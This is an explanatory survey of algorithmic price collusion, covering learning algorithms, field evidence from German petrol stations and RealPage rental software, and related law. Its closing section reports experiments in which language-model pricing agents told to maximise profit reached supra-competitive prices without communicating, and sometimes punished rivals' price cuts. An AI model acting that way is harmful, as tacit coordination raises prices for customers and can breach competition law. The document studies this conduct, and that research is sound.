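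Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied whether sellers that experiment at random can also coordinate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) summarises their results for a two-action prisoner's dilemma. If the sellers learn slowly enough, their estimates can become coupled, rising and falling together, which can sustain cooperation. The coupling can disappear under other rules for the learning rate.

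Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found a stricter kind of synchrony in UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a bandit algorithm, meaning one that learns only what its own choice earned. For each price, a UCB seller adds a bonus to its average profit so far, with larger bonuses for prices it has tried less often, and then charges the price with the highest total. UCB uses no randomness, so two copies that have earned the same profits make the same choice. Baek and colleagues explain that, when sales don't vary randomly, the two copies have the same internal state after two rounds and charge the same prices from the third. Each copy then compares prices as if it were setting the price for the whole market, so the best price in that comparison is the monopoly price.

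Random variation in sales gives the two copies different records, and Bichler and colleagues note that Hansen, Misra and Pai's result needs this variation to be small. Bichler and colleagues also describe a study by Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in which deterministic bandit programs always learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and programs that experimented at random never did. This seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose coupled learners do experiment at random. The difference may arise because a simple bandit program usually averages over its whole history, whereas a Q-learner with a constant learning rate gradually forgets old experience.

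### A learner and an optimiser

In each of these cases, a seller with better information could earn more by undercutting. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that prices can be high without such a mistake. In their main model, two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing, at prices 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, where k is at least 20. One buyer always buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if they tie. The monopoly price is 1. Undercutting pays until prices are close to zero, so with 100 possible prices the competitive price is at most 0.02.

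One seller uses a no-regret learner. Its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over p of Σ u(p, r_t) − Σ u(p_t, r_t)

where p_t is the price it charged in round t, r_t is the rival's price and u is its profit. The first sum is what the best single price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged. A program is a no-regret learner if R(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the rival does.

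The theorem covers any such learner facing any rival, called the optimiser, that earns at least as much against the learner as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random. Both sellers' average profits and the average price then stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly level. This holds however finely the range of prices is divided, even though a finer division pushes the competitive price towards zero.

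The random strategy shows why. Suppose prices are very finely divided and the optimiser draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A learner charging p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = ½. The learner settles near ½ and earns about ¼ per round. The optimiser sells in the half of rounds when its price is below ½, at an average price of ¼, and so earns about ⅛ per round. The buyer pays about ⅜ on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

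An optimiser that does at least this well must often charge prices well above zero. The learner could then have made money with a fixed, moderate price. Since it earns about as much as any fixed price would have earned, it profits too.

The proof guarantees an average price of only about 1 percent of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore computed the optimiser's best fixed distribution of prices, which gives an average price of about 0.73 when there are 100 prices to choose from. A distribution that one can check by hand gives nearly the same average. The optimiser draws prices between 0.368 and 1 so that the chance of a price of at least p is 0.368/p, which includes a 36.8 percent chance of charging the maximum. The learner then earns 0.368 on average at any price in that range, and the optimiser can adjust the distribution slightly to make a price just below 1 the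 learner's best choice. The learner sells when the optimiser charges the maximum, and the optimiser sells in all other rounds. On average, each seller earns 0.368 and the buyer pays 0.736.

The optimiser draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner has done, so it cannot punish the learner. The learner does react to past prices, but only by moving towards prices that would have earned it more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also consider a learner with no swap regret, meaning that it could not have earned noticeably more by choosing a substitute for each price it used and charging that substitute every time instead. Such a learner and the optimiser's best fixed distribution form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other program. Neither seller is failing to optimise here,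 although Calvano and colleagues had attributed high prices without punishment to such a failure.

The learner's adaptation can deter the optimiser from undercutting, much as a threat would. If the optimiser charged 0.97 in every round, it would take the whole market from a learner at 0.98 for a while, but the learner would then move to 0.96 and leave the optimiser with no sales. The learner cuts its price because doing so raises its own profit, though, not to punish the optimiser. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2026 reply by the computer scientist Jason Hartline, who argues that some high prices are better understood as non-competitive behaviour by one seller than as collusion. That description fits this case fairly well, because only the optimiser takes account of how its rival learns.

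However, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret learners, which rarely choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. Each seller then earns almost nothing, although either could have earned about ⅛ per round by charging random prices. Their regret is still close to zero because regret is calculated with the rival's actual prices held fixed, which leaves out the profit a seller could have made by leading its rival to charge more.

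### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Many firms use a simpler method, which Baek and colleagues call estimate-then-optimise. The firm fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that maximises estimated profit, adds the result to its records and repeats. The curve often leaves out rivals' prices, because the firm cannot see them in time or prefers a simpler model.

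Baek and colleagues use a market in which seller A sells 1 − p_A + 0.5 × p_B units, seller B's demand has the same form, and neither seller has any costs. The competitive price is 0.667 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose each seller has charged 0.70 half the time and 0.80 the other half. Seller A fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, and the result depends on whether B's price changes coincided with its own.

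| B's past prices (arithmetic) | A's average sales at 0.70 | A's average sales at 0.80 | Demand curve A fits | Price A then charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to A's | 0.675 | 0.575 | 1.375 − p | 0.688 |
| Same as A's in three periods out of four | 0.663 | 0.588 | 1.188 − 0.75p | 0.792 |
| Always the same as A's | 0.650 | 0.600 | 1 − 0.5p | 1.000 |

If B's price stays the same, A loses one unit of sales for each unit it adds to its own price. When B raises its price at the same time, some of B's customers switch to A and offset part of that loss. A therefore underestimates how much its customers care about price, and charges more. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Ignoring B causes it only when the two prices are correlated. In the first row A also ignores B, but it still gets the slope right and charges its best reply to B's average price of 0.75.

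Earlier models assumed some correlation from the start, but Baek and colleagues show how it can develop between sellers that begin with independent random prices. Suppose both start at around 0.80. Each one's best reply to the other is 0.70, so both cut their prices at the same time. Both sellers' records then contain correlated price changes, which flatten the fitted demand curves and stop prices from falling all the way to 0.667. If the initial experiments are very small and the process runs for long enough, prices end up back at about 0.80. Sellers that start below the competitive price do even better, because they raise their prices together and reach the monopoly price in the same limit.

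The conclusion also holds when the starting prices differ, as long as each seller starts above its best reply to the other, or each starts below it. With these demand figures, this condition is met at least 37.5 percent of the time if the two starting averages are drawn at random from a band around the competitive price. Chance still matters over short periods. When Baek and colleagues simulated sellers that both started at around 0.66, about a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price and the rest rose close to 1.

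Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, dispute that ignoring rivals reliably leads to high prices. Their sellers fit the same kind of curve but add a small random amount to every price. These random changes are independent of the rival's, so the more of them a seller's records contain, the closer the seller gets to the first row of the table. If the random changes never fade, prices settle around the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi prove this under a condition that their simulations violated by a factor of ten or more, but prices still converged in all 18 simulated settings.

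If the experiments fade, prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance. In simulations, most pairs of sellers that reduced their experiments at the same rate ended above the competitive price. When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, it learned the true slope, and prices settled near the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi reason that no seller would want to experiment less than its rivals, so all would experiment more and more until prices became competitive. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model does better still, because it learns the true demand without experimenting forever. Wu and Zeevi conclude that any high prices among sellers that ignore each other are "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

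This holds if sellers care about regret, but firms care about profit. Two sellers that experiment equally little can drift to a high price. Both then have large regret, because each could have earned more by undercutting the other, but both still earn more than they would under competition. Wu and Zeevi rule this outcome out when they compare the two modelling choices, because they assume that sellers who ignore each other never stop experimenting. Whether firms would increase their experiments until they had competed away their own profits is an open question about how managers behave.

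### Programs that reach the competitive price

Bichler and colleagues give the strongest evidence that ordinary learning programs can compete. They prove that mean-based learners reach the competitive price, or one next to it, in symmetric markets with three standard kinds of demand, including the logit demand that Calvano and colleagues used.

The argument is simplest when the cheapest seller takes the whole market. A seller charging the highest price sells only if its rival charges it too, so a slightly lower price earns a higher average profit over time. Both sellers learn to stop using the highest price. The next price down is then the highest in use, and they drop it for the same reason, continuing until prices are close to cost. The proof doesn't require the sellers to calculate what other prices would have earned, as long as they keep trying those prices.

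The theory is little help in predicting speed. In the version that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove, the bound on the number of rounds includes a factor of k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. For 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78. Results were more encouraging when Bichler and colleagues simulated four common bandit programs with 21 prices for 250,000 rounds in five markets. Prices were clearly above the competitive level only when UCB faced a copy of itself, and even then they varied widely from run to run. Pairs of different programs priced at or very near the competitive level, and the UCB effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, so they counted high prices whether or not sellers punished rivals.

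These results are consistent with the high prices found elsewhere. The outcome depends mostly on whether a seller's record for a price reflects what that price would earn if the rival kept its own price fixed. The record is out of date when the seller stops testing, and misleading when the rival's price tends to change at the same time. Continued independent experiments correct both problems. Using different software from the rival's and including the rival's price in the demand model also help. None of these measures helps against an optimiser, because the learner's records are already accurate and the optimiser has made high prices the learner's best choice.

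It is harder to say how often real markets meet the conditions for competition. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. This suggests variety, but it does not show how often direct rivals use the same algorithm.

### Searching for threats and intent

A firm that prices too high by mistake might not notice and correct it, as the demand example shows. When both sellers charge 1, A's faulty curve predicts sales of 0.5, and A sells exactly 0.5. Its forecasts are right in every period, so A sees no sign of an error in its records.

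Correcting the error might not raise a firm's profit for long either. If A alone switched to the true demand curve, it would cut its price to 0.75 and raise its profit from 0.500 to 0.563. Once B made the same correction, both would charge 0.667 and earn 0.444, less than before either corrected the error. Better optimisation would benefit customers here, although the usual worry about a proxy objective is that programs will become too good at maximising it.

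An investigator looking for collusion in the narrow sense would find very little in most of these cases. A firm that estimates demand from its own sales sends no messages to its rivals, keeps no record of their prices and has no rule for responding to them. Ignoring competitors would normally suggest independence, but here it allows the bias. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, might not start a price war either.

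Looking for bad optimisation instead would catch sellers that stopped testing or misjudged their demand, but it would miss the learner and the optimiser. The learner's regret is close to zero, so it would pass a test based on regret. The optimiser's owner could truthfully say that it had tried various price distributions and kept the one that earned the most.

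## Pricing software at German petrol stations and in American rental housing

In a simulation, researchers can read a seller's estimates or force it to cut its price, but in real markets they usually see only the prices and often don't know which firms use pricing software. The most detailed field evidence comes from German petrol stations and American rental housing. Outsiders do not know whose software each petrol station used, so neighbouring rivals may have run different programs. In the rental market, many competing landlords took recommendations from the same company, RealPage.

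### Finding the stations that adopted

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. Regulators wanted to help motorists find cheap petrol. The same records let pricing software track every rival's prices, and they give researchers a price history for every station in the country.

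*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records for the first field study of how pricing software affects competition. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise the study's methods and main figures in an article of the same name. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of buyers, so the researchers looked for signs of it in four measures of each station's behaviour: how often it changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to a rival's change, and how strongly it responded to shocks in the crude oil price and in the local weather.

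For each measure, the researchers used a standard statistical test for breaks to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. Because a single break could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four measures had their sharpest breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified. Some may have qualified by coincidence, since every record has a sharpest break even where little changed. But coincidence would not explain why most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

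Comparing adopters with other stations could still overstate the software's effect, because an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. Assad and colleagues needed an instrument, which is a variable that makes a station more likely to adopt but affects its margin in no other way. They based theirs on the station's brand, because brand headquarters had helped stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, and may have done the same for pricing software. The researchers could not observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. When that share rises, a station of that brand becomes more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own manager.

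This works only if headquarters changed nothing else at the same time. A brand that introduced the software together with a policy of charging more would produce the same pattern. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also used local broadband quality as an instrument, since most of this software runs in the cloud. The results were similar and somewhat larger. A brand's pricing policy is unlikely to vary with local broadband quality, so this check makes a simultaneous policy change a less plausible explanation.

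### Margins with and without a rival

A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price. Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average, but stations without a local rival saw no increase. In the 2021 draft, the highest prices at such stations fell. If the software had raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, these stations should have gained too.

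In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing software. The increase was almost 40 percent compared with markets where no station had adopted it. In the 2021 draft, which covered two-station markets, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software. When both did, prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, or about 2 euros for a 50-litre tank.

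Many accounts give lower figures, 9 and 28 percent, from Assad's 2020 working paper. The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey, still gives 28 percent while citing the 2024 article.

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise when all local rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | not given in the abstract | 9%, only where there were rivals | 28% (two stations) |
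| Draft, January 2021 | about 30%, from three measures | about 9% | about 38% (two stations) |
| Journal version, 2024 | about 20%, from four measures | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The pattern survived a change in the definition of an adopter, which is reassuring. The size of the average effect is less certain.

### What the petrol prices leave open

Assad and colleagues argue in the 2021 draft that the programs learned not to compete. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. A station in such a market also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A seller making its best short-run reply would normally follow its rival in both directions, so the difference is some evidence that the immediate cuts were punishment.

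The delay is weaker evidence. A program that changed its price every ten minutes, day and night, would make about 52,600 pricing decisions in a year. The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. Petrol software could have learned in the same way within a year only with a large head start, which it may have had, since vendors say that their programs first train on past prices and sales. But demand estimates that slowly drift upwards together, or a vendor improving its product, could also explain the delay.

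Evidence from Sweden also weakens the case for learned punishment. Unlike the German researchers, Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew which program each station used and when, from 2021 to 2023. Simple rule-based programs were widespread. Where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, algorithms reacted faster to price cuts than people did. A fast reaction to a price cut may therefore come from a hand-written rule.

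Only a few Swedish stations used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German result, because German margins rose in small markets only when every station had adopted AI, and with so few adopters in Sweden, most of them presumably faced rivals without it.

Software may be able to raise prices without learning. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites earlier studies by Brown and MacKay and by Musolff, which found that repricing programs can lead to higher prices. These programs set a firm's price by a fixed rule based on its rival's price, and most cannot learn.

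The German price data do not identify the software each station used. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If neighbouring rivals bought the same program, the vendor could have coordinated their prices, and the result would be little evidence of how independent learners behave. Clark and Ershov therefore call for a census of the software stations use. They also know of no direct evidence that any vendor or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively.

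The programs' exact objective is also unknown. Vendors say their software is designed to maximise profit, but a chain could set it to maximise the combined profit of all its stations or to protect its sales. Without the program and its settings, researchers cannot tell whether an agent pursued its proxy objective too well or made a mistake that happened to be profitable.

### One recommender for many landlords

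RealPage, based in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Independent learners have to discover high prices through experience, but a vendor that advises competing landlords could reach them more directly. It has information about both buildings, so it can count a tenant who leaves one client for another as kept instead of lost. The pair that charges the monopoly price in the two-seller market described earlier treats customers who switch between them the same way.

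We can use the formulas for that market to calculate what happens when only some landlords use a common recommender. We add a third seller with the same cost and quality as the first two, and assume that the recommender maximises its clients' combined profit, that the clients accept its prices, and that any other seller maximises its own profit.

| Sellers using the recommender (arithmetic) | Price each user charges | Customers each user gets | Price each non-user charges | Customers each non-user gets |
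|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.370 | 32.5% |
| Two of three | 1.541 | 26.9% | 1.430 | 41.9% |
| All three | 2.000 | 25.0% | – | – |

As more sellers adopt the software, the users' price rises and each user sells less. The outsider in the second row also raises its price and still gains customers, so it benefits from the others' coordination.

Clients still have an incentive to reject the advice. When all three charge 2.000, each earns 0.250, but one that cut its price to about 1.62 would earn 0.374 until the others responded. A shared recommender therefore removes the need to learn a high price, but clients still need a reason to charge it. For this reason, one term of RealPage's later settlement with the US Justice Department matters somewhat. ProPublica reports that the company must remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices.

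Pooled data can affect rents even if the software maximises each landlord's profit separately. A landlord normally knows its own vacancies and its rivals' advertised rents, but a vendor can also learn what tenants in other buildings actually pay. RealPage says that its software first uses a property's own rents and availability to decide whether the rent should change. It then uses aggregated, anonymised data from many sources to estimate how strongly renters respond to price, and so how large the change should be. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing and Housing Justice* sets out the case of critics and litigants, who allege that hundreds of landlords in one city receive similar recommendations from a shared dataset, which RealPage's description would not rule out.

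### Estimating the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim gathered data by hand on which management companies had adopted pricing software, and matched it to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. The two dominant products were RealPage's YieldStar and LRO, a rival that RealPage bought in December 2017.

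Higher rents alone would not show that landlords were coordinating, because software can also help them follow the market more closely. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged less than comparable buildings without it and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. Landlords who were only coordinating would have had no reason to cut rents below their competitors' in a recession, so the software apparently did make rents more responsive to the market.

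Calder-Wang and Kim then found that adopters charged more and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, as in the table above. More responsive pricing alone would have moved rent and occupancy in the same direction. The spread of the other vendor's software had no statistically significant effect. However, neighbourhoods with more software might also have had higher costs, which would raise rents and lower occupancy without any coordination.

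To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated from data on ten cities how readily renters switch between buildings. Given these patterns, any assumption about how landlords set rents implies a markup for each building, and subtracting the markup from the rent leaves an implied cost. If the assumption is right, the implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only demand and markups. Before the takeover, the assumption that users of the same software maximised their joint profit did better on this test than the assumption that each maximised its own. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. The test was inconclusive for the merged company, which fits RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate.

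Calder-Wang and Kim's main estimate is that coordination added $25 per apartment per month in 2019, across 4.2 million apartments. This is the difference between the markups implied by the two assumptions, so it does not measure how much rents changed when landlords adopted the software. It also leaves out the lower rents of the recession years. The size of the effect is far from settled. They put the annual total at about $1.5 billion, although $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion. In their slides for a conference six days later, they give $53 a month.

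The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, likewise tried to isolate the effect of coordination. According to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, the Council estimated that coordination cost renters $70 a month in buildings that used the software, or more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

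Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol doubt that landlords have much to gain from coordination. Managerial Econ (2026) summarises their argument that a nearly full building cannot take in many of a rival's tenants, so such buildings already compete less and have less to gain from colluding. The three also argue that sharing occupancy information intensifies competition. The first point clearly applies to apartments, since average occupancy in the ten-city sample was 94.8 percent, which leaves about five vacancies in a 100-unit building. High occupancy would reduce the gains from coordination but not eliminate them.

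Nobody outside RealPage has shown how its software would have coordinated rents. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, and they say their results are not forensic evidence of price fixing. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of shared information from that of collusion, because shared information can change prices even among landlords who compete.

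### The law on shared and separate software

Clark and Ershov write that competition law mostly targets agreements, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break it in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rise. American and British authorities have since acted on pricing algorithms, mainly where competitors share software or data.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. WSOC-TV describes a final judgment. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information when it recommends rents and stop training its models on leases still in force. It can't model local effects for any area smaller than a state. It also accepted a monitor for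 three years, as Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reported, but pays no financial penalty. Because the parties settled, the court did not have to decide whether RealPage had broken the law.

The settlement binds RealPage, and prosecutors pursued landlords separately. A judge approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). The court also issued a consent judgment against another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). None of this restricts landlords whose separate programs use only public prices, and RealPage may still advise competing landlords within the new limits.

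Cutting off one firm's access to data on its rivals' prices can weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found this in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, which studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement left one firm without detailed data on its rivals' prices. A firm that cannot see its rivals' price cuts cannot respond to them quickly, which commits it to its own price and makes it easier for everyone to charge more. RealPage's case differs because the limits cover all its clients, but a similar imbalance could arise if landlords using another vendor kept their pooled data.

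California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "common" pricing algorithms. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that these are algorithms that have at least two users and rely on competitor data. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also bans coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Both the firms that use the software and the vendors that distribute it can be liable. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) recounts that legislators first planned to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but dropped the idea. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.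 It does not cover two firms that each run their own program and never communicate.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further within that market. It forbids companies to operate or license software that performs a "coordinating function" for landlords. Under the text quoted in Rosen's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), a landlord who follows such software's recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Prosecutors would not have to show that the landlords spoke to one another. The software must still perform the coordination, and Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) advises landlords to confirm that their tools use only their own data. Separate programs that each learn only from their owner's records would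 seem to fall outside the law, even if rents rise.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in *AI and collusion* that autonomous pricing agents could, in theory, learn to coordinate without human instruction. The main British ban on collusion applies only where firms have an agreement or a "concerted practice", so it may not cover agents that never communicate. Where it does apply, firms that use the software face fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover. Vendors can also be liable if they base advice to competitors on each one's confidential data or help them exchange it. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, the CMA is investigating rival hotel chains and CoStar, which operates a price-benchmarking tool that they used.

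According to Pinsent Masons, separate CMA guidance makes firms responsible for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied the agents. But the guidance covers consumer law, which deals with how a firm treats its customers, not with whether its prices are competitive.

The CMA may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. Of the American and British measures described here, only this one could clearly apply to two separate programs that raised prices without exchanging anything. The CMA would still have to show that coordination was harming competition, which is difficult when the investigator has the prices but not the programs, as at the German petrol stations.

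## Language models told to maximise profit, with no way to talk

A firm can also hand its pricing to a language model, a program trained on a large body of text that carries out instructions in ordinary language. A Q-learner learns only from its own sales, whereas a language model starts with whatever its training text contained about prices, customers and competitors. These agents are easier to study than the software at German petrol stations, because researchers write the instructions and can see all of the agent's inputs. Most of the experiments follow a design that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) and have extended several times since, most recently in August 2026.

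### What GPT-4 saw and what it charged

Fish and colleagues put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learners, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They changed only the units, multiplying quantities by 100 and, in two thirds of the runs, all amounts of money by 3.2 or 10, because a language model may react to the size of a number. The prices below are in the original units.

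Every period, each copy received a new prompt, which is the text a model works from. The prompt began with the task of setting prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gave the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of both sellers' prices and the copy's own sales and profit for up to 100 past periods. It did not include the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a program. The copies could not exchange messages.

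A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the prompt also contained two short files that the copy had written in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. The copy replied with its observations, a new version of each file and a price. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after every period.

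In one example, the two sellers opened at 1.50 and 3.75, and by the ninth period both charged 1.80. One seller had written in its insights that pricing slightly below the rival earned the most. Its records supported this, since it had earned 0.529 when it charged 1.75 and the rival charged 2.50, compared with 0.327 when both charged 1.80. But the rival had responded to its price cuts by lowering its own price.

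The main experiment had 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two versions of the instructions. With both versions, average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. The Q-learners had needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. Fish and colleagues call the result "autonomous algorithmic collusion", a term they use for any high prices that learning programs reach without human design, whether or not the programs punish price cuts.

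### Two ways to ask for profit

Both versions of the instructions told the copy to pursue long-run profit and explore different strategies. One repeated the profit goal and added that the copy "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the copy that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

With the reminder about lower prices, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain, calculated from the reported profits, was 55 percent. With the repeated profit goal, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

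Fish and colleagues asked both kinds of agent 20 times whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and every answer was yes. The reminder therefore added no new information, but apparently changed how much weight the model gave to this fact.

Wording had a similar effect in a repeated auction where the higher of two bidders wins and pays its own bid. If both bidders value the item equally, competition should push their bids up to that value and leave them no profit. In 12 runs with each wording, bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while those reminded that higher bids win more often made 0.6 percent.

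Both versions of the pricing instructions state the same proxy objective, so a firm could pick either without thinking about its rival. In 21 runs that paired the two versions, prices stayed above the competitive level, but the seller with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm that judges its software by whether it beats a competitor would therefore prefer the reminder, even though two firms earn less when both use it than when both use the other version.

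### Newer models and other markets

GPT-4 is now an old model, so Fish and colleagues reran the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Over 21 runs with the repeated profit goal, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72.

The reported profits correspond to a gain of only 43 percent, whereas the demand formula gives a gain of 89 percent for two sellers that both charge 1.79 in every period. In some runs, then, the sellers must have charged quite different prices from each other, or prices far from the average. GPT-5.2 reliably priced above the competitive level but was much less reliable at finding the prices that would have earned the sellers the most.

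Language models can also restrict competition where firms choose quantities. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms selling several products divided the market between them without exchanging messages. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that each of two firms in that experiment withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation of this kind would also happen under competition, because it saves costs.

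The high prices have at least three possible explanations. The models may avoid undercutting because they expect it to start a price war. They may have picked up habits from their training text, such as a usual markup or a preference for stability, that have little to do with the rival. Or two copies of one model may reach the same high price because they respond alike to the same situation, as identical copies of the bandit program UCB do.

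### Fear of a price war, and whether anyone would start one

Fish and colleagues tested the strategic explanation by rewriting the agents' notes. They restarted a finished run from an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had it set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038 over 4,032 trials. The insights were erased in both sets of trials, so erasing them cannot explain both the increase and the decrease.

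What a copy of the model writes about price wars therefore affects the next price it sets. It is less clear how much of the high price this explains, because fewer than 0.3 percent of the sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

The agents' fear might also be unfounded. Fish and colleagues found that sellers tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they describe as consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller that maximises only its current profit would also respond this way, because a rival's cut lowers its own most profitable price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller in this market would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. Even with the instructions that produced the highest prices, Fish and colleagues measured a response of 0.10 in the next period, and their estimates imply about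 0.20 in the long run. The two measures are not fully comparable, but they don't suggest unusually harsh retaliation.

Tran and Yu measured retaliation directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared the rival's next price in the copy with its price in the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so for models run on the researchers' own machines, nearly all the difference came from the cut. As a check, they applied the test to Q-learners, which responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the forced one.

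Of nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, followed the cut by 0.23, less than a seller maximising current profit would. Tran and Yu also report that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

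These results are consistent with each other if the sellers expect undercutting to start a price war, but it usually wouldn't. A seller with that expectation will keep its price high even if its rival would do nothing, and the expectation goes untested unless the seller undercuts. High prices sustained this way are not collusion under the narrow definition.

### Instructions to be impatient

A seller that reasons about retaliation should also charge less if it places no value on future profits. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers. They told each agent to use a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). A run ended when the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. Each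 condition had 10 runs.

Two patient sellers reached an average price of 1.80, and two impatient ones reached the competitive price of 1.47, as the theory of repeated games predicts. A patient seller paired with an impatient one ended at 1.62. The price also fell to 1.58 when both sellers were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, but its instruction gave a strategic seller no need to lower its price. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and the average price stayed at 1.69 over 12 runs. That instruction is compatible with a discount factor of 0.95, and threats can sustain the monopoly price in this market at any discount factor above about 0.39.

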